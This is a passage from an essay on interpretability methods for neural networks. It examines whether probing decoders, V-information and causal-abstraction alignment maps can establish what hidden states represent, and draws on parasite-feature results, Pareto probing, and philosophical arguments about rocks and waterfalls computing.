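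Specificity seems to measure what processing achieves without limiting the decoder, but only if layers discard information. If a later layer of the toy network kept only whether the coordinates differ, specificity to modifiers would rise from 1/2 to 1. Pohl and colleagues report a similar trend in vision, where later areas are more specific to complex features such as object category, although sensitivity can only stay the same or fall. If different sentences always get different sequences of states, the sequences have the same entropy at every layer and the same information about any property, so specificity and invariance cannot distinguish the layers either.

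The fourth dimension, functionality, is whether later processes use the information. Pohl and colleagues argue that no information measure can establish this by itself, because it is a causal question. They give the example of a brain area that receives activity spilling over from the area that represents an apple's ripeness. Its activity predicts both the ripeness and the decision to eat the apple, but plays no part in the decision. Some methods measure how much of the information about the feature also appears in the behaviour, but an unobserved common cause could still explain the overlap. Interventions provide much stronger evidence. When Salzman and colleagues stimulated neurons that respond most strongly to a particular direction of motion, the animals' reports of the direction they perceived shifted towards it.

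Usable information therefore tests for Harding's first criterion and for a version of Pohl and colleagues' sensitivity limited to what V can extract. It cannot test for use or functionality, because it depends only on how states and labels occur together, not on what the network later does with the states. It also cannot establish misrepresentation, because a confident wrong prediction may be the decoder's mistake, and later layers may interpret the same state correctly.

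### Were the tests only meant as evidence?

A defender of decoding can reply that none of this is an objection, because the tests are meant to provide evidence of representation, or to test one necessary part of it, rather than to define it. How well this reply works depends on whose claims we consider.

It is a fair defence of most of the machine-learning proposals. Hewitt and Liang offered selectivity as a way to choose between decoders. Hewitt and colleagues treated the decoder class as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a property, and Pimentel and colleagues described their architectural measure as an upper limit on what a component extracts. Voita and Titov drew conclusions about which states encode a property better, but code length supports those conclusions if "encode" refers to how easily a decoder can learn the property. Pagani and colleagues went further and claimed an effect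 on the model's behaviour. They tested this claim by intervening, but their results support it only weakly.

Some neuroscientists have made a stronger claim. According to Ritchie and colleagues, Kriegeskorte and Kievit define a property as explicitly represented if a linear combination of the neurons' activities can read it out, so a linear decoder's success is enough to establish explicit representation. Other researchers have used decoding without claiming anything about what the neurons represent. Kok and colleagues found that when people saw an orientation they expected, V1 was less active but the orientation was easier to decode. They concluded that expectations affect early visual processing, and this conclusion does not depend on the dictum.

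The reply also does not answer Ritchie and colleagues, because the dictum is already a claim about evidence. Evidence is strong if it is much more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose a decoder succeeds for 95% of the properties a network represents and 80% of those it does not. If we initially gave a property a 50% chance of being represented, a success would raise that probability to only 54%. If a control task and an untrained baseline reduced the 80% to 20%, a success would raise the probability to 83%.

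The figures are invented, but they show how tighter tests could help even though none is a sufficient condition. Such tests would eliminate successes that are due to the decoder or the network's architecture. Information that training put into the states but later layers ignore would still pass, and nobody has good figures for how common this is. Elazar and colleagues' results for BERT suggest that it is common enough to matter, since the properties that decoders recovered best were not reliably the ones that mattered most to the task.

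## Is the choice of decoder class arbitrary?

Selectivity, V-information and description length all require someone to choose a decoder class, and a different choice can change the result. A critic might conclude that such tests cannot discover what a network represents:

1. Whether a hidden state passes a test for representing a property depends on the decoder class.
2. Nothing in the hidden state favours one decoder class over another.
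3. So the investigator, and not the network, decides where merely correlating with a property ends and representing it begins.

### How far the verdict varies

The first premise needs some qualification. Xu and colleagues prove that a decoder class leaves no more uncertainty about a property than any smaller class it contains. If both classes can match the overall frequencies of the labels, as linear decoders with an offset can, the larger one extracts at least as much V-information. If the threshold for passing is fixed, enlarging the class can therefore change the result only from fail to pass.

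When neither of two decoder classes contains the other, each can extract more information than the other about some property. Suppose a state consists of two signs, a and b, and a class has only one decoder that uses the state. This decoder checks whether the signs differ, and all the others ignore the state and give fixed probabilities. The class meets Xu and colleagues' condition of optional ignorance. It extracts 1 bit about whether the signs differ and 0 bits about a, while for linear decoders these amounts are reversed.

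Anyone who can tailor the decoder class in this way can get either verdict on any property that the state determines. The first premise is therefore true, and whether the argument succeeds depends on whether there is a good reason to reject some classes.

### What a decoder class treats as the same

A decoder class also determines which differences between states do not matter. Suppose a recoding T replaces each state h with T(h), and one can always recover h from T(h). If someone applies a decoder f to the recoded states, the combination f[T(h)] is itself a decoder for the original states. Write V∘T for the class of all such combinations, with T leaving the empty input ∅ as it is. Then

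H_V(Y|T(h)) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[T(h)](Y)] = H_{V∘T}(Y|h)

The V-entropy H_V(Y) does not involve the state, so it stays the same. If combining V with T gives back the same class, V∘T = V, it follows that

I_V(T(h) → Y) = I_V(h → Y)

Linear decoders are an example. Let T(h) = Ah + d, where A is an invertible matrix and d a list of offsets. A linear decoder with weights w and offset c gives the recoded state the score

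w·(Ah + d) + c = (Aᵀw)·h + (w·d + c)

This is again a linear decoder for h, and because A is invertible, every linear decoder arises in this way. Linear V-information is therefore the same for any two sets of states that differ only by an invertible affine recoding. Other classes ignore fewer recodings or more:

| Decoder class | Recodings it ignores |
|---|---|
| Linear in a single coordinate | Reordering, rescaling and shifting the coordinates |
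| Linear, with a cap on the Euclidean length of the weights | Rotations, reflections and shifts |
| Linear, with unlimited weights | All invertible affine recodings |
| All functions | All invertible recodings |

Here are three versions of the two-sign state, with the linear V-information about each property in bits. The second version rotates the state by 45 degrees, and the third replaces b with the product ab:

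| State | a is +1 | b is +1 | a and b differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (a, ab) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

One can recover a and b from all three versions, so each carries 1 bit of Shannon information about a. If we choose linear decoders, the first two versions count as the same representation and the third as a different one. Allowing only decoders that read a single coordinate separates the first two as well, because the best single coordinate of the rotated state gives only half a bit about a.

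This makes the second premise more precise. We may be able to tell which recodings matter from the network a hidden state belongs to, though not from a collection of vectors alone. Suppose the next layer starts by multiplying the state h by a weight matrix W. If we recode h as Ah, for any invertible matrix A, we can keep the network's outputs the same by replacing W with WA⁻¹, because (WA⁻¹)(Ah) = Wh. The adjusted network has the same architecture and behaviour, which is a reason to say that it represents the same things. No weight matrix can undo the recoding that replaces b with ab, so the adjusted network would need an extra component to do so.

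This reason for using linear decoders doesn't depend on convenience, but it has two gaps. First, each block in GPT-2 starts by subtracting the mean of the state's numbers and dividing by their standard deviation. Many rotations preserve this normalisation, but uneven stretching doesn't, so fewer recodings are equivalent for GPT-2 than for linear decoders. Second, different decoder classes can be unaffected by the same recodings. Decoders that can also use squares and products of coordinates are unaffected by all invertible affine recodings too, yet they extract 1 bit from (a, b) about whether the signs differ. The architecture can therefore rule out some classes, but it still leaves more than one to choose from.

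### Interventions need a class too

Tests that intervene on the states might seem to avoid the problem, because they examine what the network does. In causal abstraction, one of the most developed of these tests, a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's states has the same effects as changing the algorithm's variables.

Suppose a network sees two pairs of objects and must answer yes if both pairs match or neither does. Let a be +1 if the first pair matches and −1 if not, and let b do the same for the second pair. A natural algorithm works out a and b and then compares them. Researchers test whether a network implements it with interchange interventions:

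1. They run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and record the hidden state for each.
2. They apply an invertible function φ, the alignment map, to both states, and assign some of the resulting coordinates to one of the algorithm's variables, such as a.
3. They copy those coordinates from the source to the base, apply φ⁻¹, and let the network continue from the resulting state.
4. They check whether the output is what the algorithm would give after copying the same variable.

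The share of cases that agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

If the network's state is (a, b), no map is needed. When both pairs match in the base but the first pair doesn't match in the source, copying a from the source into the base turns (1, 1) into (−1, 1). The answer changes from yes to no, as in the algorithm.

Now suppose that the state is (a, ab) and the network reports the second coordinate. Copying the first coordinate doesn't change the answer. But if φ multiplies the second coordinate by the sign of the first, it recovers b. Copying a and then applying φ⁻¹ turns (1, 1) into (−1, −1), and the answer becomes no. No invertible linear map achieves this for every base and source, so the second network implements the algorithm only when we allow nonlinear maps.

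The invariance argument also has a causal counterpart. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that combining an invertible translation with an existing alignment carries an algorithm over to a recoded network. If all invertible maps are allowed, recoding the network never changes which algorithms it implements.

### Any algorithm, any network

Sutter and colleagues prove that unrestricted maps make the test trivial. If φ can be any invertible function, a network implements every algorithm for its task, provided that:

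- the possible inputs are countable, as sentences are;
- different inputs give different states at every layer;
- at every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer;
- the network solves the task.

The proof relies on the state identifying the input. The map can therefore compute each of the algorithm's variables, store it in its own coordinate, and keep the remaining information in the spare coordinates. Copying a coordinate may create a combination that no input produces, but φ⁻¹ can send it to a state from which the network produces the required output. The map then contains the algorithm, much as a decoder can contain a French dictionary.

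Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps in practice. Their first network had three layers of 16 units and did the task with two pairs, with each object given as a list of four numbers. With linear maps, the accuracy of the algorithm that compares both pairs dropped sharply at the third layer, which suggests that the relevant variables are harder to find there. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect at all three layers, so a conclusion about where the network keeps a variable depended on the kind of map. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights.

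They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on texts such as "Anna and Ben met at the shop. Ben gave the ticket to". The correct continuation is "Anna". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order the second time, and uses it to choose the answer. With nonlinear maps, they reached 100% on untrained models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters.

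Simpler maps began to work as the largest model trained. The model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout, even before training, whereas maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training progressed. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance.

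An untrained network has learned nothing about names, so any alignment with it reflects what the map can do. Linear maps look better by this standard, and Sutter and colleagues are inclined to think the model encodes the variable linearly. They say they cannot justify this formally. They also say that linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the network itself, which suggests that linear maps can learn some of the task too.

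Some of the nonlinear maps were probably memorising. The maps failed when the test texts used different names from the training texts. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn one that works on new inputs.

### Linear maps can mislead as well

The theorem does not apply if φ is restricted to linear functions, but some spurious alignments remain possible. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with an added neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. Nothing later in the network uses this neuron, yet a linear map can make the neuron appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

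Here is a simple version. Let the state be (g, s), where g is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. The network ignores g and produces a plural verb if s is positive. All the subjects in the test are singular, with s = −1. Take the invertible linear map

φ(g, s) = (g, s − g)

A masculine base has the state (−1, −1), which φ sends to (−1, 0). Copying the first coordinate from a feminine source gives (1, 0), and φ⁻¹ turns this into (1, 1). Now s is positive, so the verb becomes plural, although g had no influence on the verb before the intervention. φ has connected a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that controls the output. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that suitable linear maps exist whenever the two directions separate the states and outputs clearly enough, and that rotations suffice under stricter conditions.

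They found such features in real models by using rotations followed by an unconstrained linear map on just two coordinates. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, these maps made the verb's number depend on the subject's gender, which it does not do in English.

A more worrying case involves Llama 3.1 8B and two-digit addition. Researchers had plausibly suggested that the model represents whether the units digits add up to more than 9, and uses this to determine whether to carry a one. The maps yielded a feature that behaved this way. For example, replacing the feature's value in 27 + 64 with its value from a sum without a carry should change the answer from 91 to 81.

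But when Sutter and colleagues varied the two coordinates separately, the direction that distinguished sums with a carry was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer by 10. The two directions were not perpendicular for subject-verb agreement, a genuine case. Deleting both coordinates lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of coordinates left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The drop is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, and other parts of the model may have compensated, so these results are good evidence but not proof that the model does not rely on the feature.

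Separating parasite features from real ones also takes some judgement. The definition requires the two directions to be causally independent, a condition Sutter and colleagues leave partly informal. We know that gender and verb number are unrelated in English, but we might have no such knowledge about a property nobody understands yet.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as a necessary condition for a valid interpretation and looks for further conditions. The parasite features show that accuracy under interventions is not sufficient, even with a restricted class of maps.

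### A true claim that explains nothing

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that every suitable network implements every algorithm if we allow all translations. They regard this as a minimal sense of implementation, in which the translation still shows exactly how to intervene on the network to produce any effect that the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every true claim of implementation in this sense explains the network's behaviour.

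Geiger and colleagues' main example is a circuit for comparing two pairs, equivalent to the network with the state (a, ab). It calculates whether the first pair matches and, separately, the final answer. A translation recovers b, which is whether the second pair matches, but it seems wrong to explain the circuit's success by saying that it represents b. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is really about explanation. We normally want an explanation to help us predict what a system will do in new situations. If a child compares each pair and then compares the results, we expect the child to manage with arrows instead of faces, as long as the child can tell whether two arrows match. A translation that has little to do with how the system works gives us no reason to expect the system to manage in new situations.

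On this view, researchers should prefer maps whose alignments carry over to new inputs. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would handle changes to a task, such as prices in Turkish lira. They also emphasise that the nonlinear maps guaranteed by the theorem were hard to learn, but this was true for only one of the three algorithms for comparing pairs. For that algorithm, which copies the first object, the score stayed at about 50%. For the other two, the maps worked almost perfectly on the trained network.

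Testing predictions on new inputs gives researchers a check independent of the accuracy they trained the map to achieve, and the maps that failed on new names would fail it. But some arbitrary choices remain. Researchers have to decide which new inputs count, and a parasite feature can pass if these are too similar to the old ones. The features for verb number and addition both worked on examples that Sutter and colleagues had held back from training. Geiger and colleagues themselves expect the right restrictions on maps to differ between kinds of system and kinds of task.

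### Rocks and waterfalls

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a rock computes anything. Hilary Putnam and John Searle used arguments like the following to show that a naive account of computation is far too permissive. On this account, a physical system performs a computation if we can map its states onto the states of the computation. Suppose a rock passes through states r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄ as it warms up. If we label r₁ and r₃ as p and the other two as q, the rock counts as running a program that alternates between p and q.

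As Geiger and colleagues explain, David Chalmers replied that the mapping must respect causal structure. He requires each component of the computation's state to correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and the causal relations between these parts to match the computation. The labels on the rock fail this test because nothing in the rock corresponds to the program's separate components. But the theorem about alignment maps strengthens the old argument, because those maps do reproduce the effects of interventions on each variable.

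In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson considers the claim that a waterfall plays chess. Anyone who makes this claim needs one procedure that translates each chess position into a state of the waterfall, and another that translates a later state back into a move. If these procedures have to work out the move, the waterfall contributes nothing. Aaronson concludes that the claim has content only if the translation can run in a model of computation too weak to solve either the chess problem or the waterfall problem.

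Complexity theorists already follow a similar rule. They often compare two problems by showing how to solve one using a device that solves the other. A procedure powerful enough to solve the first problem by itself doesn't need the device, so theorists restrict the procedure to a weaker class. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that consults the waterfall, there would be an equally good program that doesn't, using similar time and memory.

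A decoder is also a translation, so the rule suggests limiting V to decoders that cannot predict the property from the network's input alone. If such a decoder can predict the property from the hidden state, the network must have done some of the computation. Linear decoders meet this condition when the input is (a, b) and the property is whether a and b have different signs, so if a linear decoder finds the answer in a later state, the network has calculated something. Linear decoders do not meet the condition when the property is the usual French translation of each word, because they can store the dictionary and apply it directly to the words. The nonlinear alignment maps fail in a similar way, because they succeed with untrained networks, which correspond to the waterfalls in this example.

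However, the rule would disqualify linear decoders for the network that counts open brackets and uses the count to decide when to close one, even though that network clearly represents the count. The count is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, so a linear decoder can calculate it from the text by giving each opening bracket a weight of 1 and each closing bracket a weight of −1. Aaronson's condition is a good test of whether the network did work that the decoder could not have done, but a network can also represent something that was easy to calculate.

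The rule also doesn't always decide between the remaining classes. Suppose a network appends the product ab to the state (a, b), then rotates the coordinates that hold a and ab by 45 degrees. Linear decoders still extract 1 bit about whether the signs of a and b differ, while decoders limited to a single coordinate extract half a bit. Both classes satisfy the rule, because neither could compute the answer from a and b alone.

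### Reporting every level of complexity

If no single decoder class is right, researchers could report results for many. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) recommend plotting each decoder's accuracy against its complexity. A decoder is Pareto optimal if no other decoder is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal decoders form a curve called the Pareto frontier. The area under this curve, the Pareto hypervolume, summarises how accurately decoders can predict from the states across all levels of complexity.

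They argue that neither accuracy nor simplicity is enough alone. When only accuracy matters, the best decoder measures how much the sentence reveals about the property. States that only assign each word a number almost always beat BERT's on parts of speech and dependency labels if simplicity is the sole criterion, because word identity is the most useful clue for these tasks and a very simple decoder can use little else.

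For linear decoders, Pimentel and colleagues measured complexity by the rank of the weight matrix, roughly the number of independent directions the decoder uses, or by the nuclear norm, a continuous measure of the matrix's size. Their other measure, how well a decoder could memorise shuffled labels, works for any type of decoder. Even when they compared the whole curve of accuracy against complexity, fastText's fixed word vectors seemed to encode more about grammar than BERT on simple labelling tasks. They attribute this to the simplicity of the tasks. When the decoders had to produce whole dependency trees, models that use context had a large advantage.

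The curve contains more information than any point on it, but it cannot always rank two sets of states. Suppose decoders for state A are 90% accurate at every complexity, while those for state B are 60% accurate below a complexity of 5 and 98% accurate above it. The area under a curve is finite only if complexity has an upper limit, so someone has to choose one:

| Upper limit on complexity | Area for A | Area for B |
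|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 7.9 |
| 40 | 36.0 | 37.3 |

A is better with the lower limit and B with the higher one. Pimentel and colleagues advise against reporting the area without the curve. Showing the curves would at least reveal that they cross. They also acknowledge that a researcher can choose a complexity measure that favours particular decoders. Description length has the same problem because it depends on priors. To say whether a state represents a property, we would still need to decide which part of the curve matters.

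### Requiring different classes to agree

Another response is that a state represents a property only if the test is positive for every reasonable decoder class. Scientists often trust a result more if it holds under different methods, and this rule would prevent anyone from getting a positive result by picking a convenient class.

When the decoder classes contain one another, a state that passes with the smallest class also passes with the larger ones at the same threshold, provided they can all match the label frequencies. Requiring linear decoders, decoders with one hidden layer and decoders with two to agree is therefore the same as requiring linear decoders to succeed. The larger classes add no independent evidence, and the test still depends on which class is chosen as the smallest reasonable one.

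The rule would also reject properties that the network uses but the smallest class cannot read. If that class is linear, one such property is whether two signs differ. But the rule would accept the French dictionary wherever linear decoders can store it, because every larger class can store it too.

Agreement across decoder classes is more useful for comparisons, because their results can reverse as the class grows. Finding that one layer gives more V-information than another with every class is stronger evidence than finding it with only one. But if agreement were required, many comparisons would have no winner. Even with the same class, different measures can favor different layers, as accuracy and selectivity did for parts of speech in ELMo.

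### Letting the consumer choose

The invariance argument is another reason to take the decoder class from the component that reads the state, as in the architectural bottleneck principle. Measurements with such a class are unchanged by exactly those recodings that the component could undo with new weights. This choice also excludes the custom-built class that can compute whether two signs differ but cannot recover either sign, unless the network has such a component.

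A hidden state usually feeds many later components. Transformer blocks add their output to the state instead of replacing it, so later attention heads, feed-forward blocks and the output layer can all use it. These components differ in what they can compute. If a feed-forward block can read a property from the state and the output layer cannot, the principle gives conflicting answers about whether the state represents that property.

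Using the network's next component as the decoder would be simple but would miss properties that only a later component uses. If a property counted as represented whenever any component could read it, the result would depend on the most powerful component, even if its trained weights never extract the property. The architecture gives a list of possible decoders, but choosing one requires a further argument.

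### Represented for whom?

One could also accept that a state represents a property only relative to a class of decoders. "State h represents property Y" would then be short for "state h represents Y for decoders in V". Xu and colleagues treat V-information this way, and see it as an advantage that the definition makes the assumptions explicit.

A verdict can depend on the decoder class without being arbitrary. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs in amounts that are harmless to people, so whether it is poisonous depends on the animal. For a given animal, though, the answer depends on chemistry and biology, not on who is asking. Similarly, once we specify a decoder class, the property and the inputs, the V-information is a fact about the states, and results for different classes do not contradict each other.

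The investigator chooses only which relation to study, and whether that relation holds depends on the network. The critic's argument therefore fails as it stands, even if nothing in a hidden state determines which decoder to use.

The best objection to this reply is that it makes representing a property too easy. Some decoder can read any property that the state determines, so every such property is represented for some decoder. The state of an untrained network represents the French translation of each word for a decoder with a dictionary, in the same sense that a waterfall represents good chess moves for anyone who can work them out. These claims are true, but they describe the decoder's abilities. The toxicity of chocolate for dogs is interesting partly because dogs exist and sometimes eat it, and what a state represents for a decoder is likewise more interesting if such a decoder exists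 and uses the state.

To keep the choice from being arbitrary, we have to use a reader that receives the state, and what we want to explain should determine which one. An engineer who builds a detector for some property needs to know what the detector can read. A linguist who says that BERT rejected a sentence because it misclassified a noun as a verb is making a claim about BERT's later layers, since they produced the rejection. An outside decoder is then relevant only if it reads the state as those layers do. The error the linguist wants to explain therefore determines the appropriate reader, although finding out how that reader works may be much harder than training a decoder.
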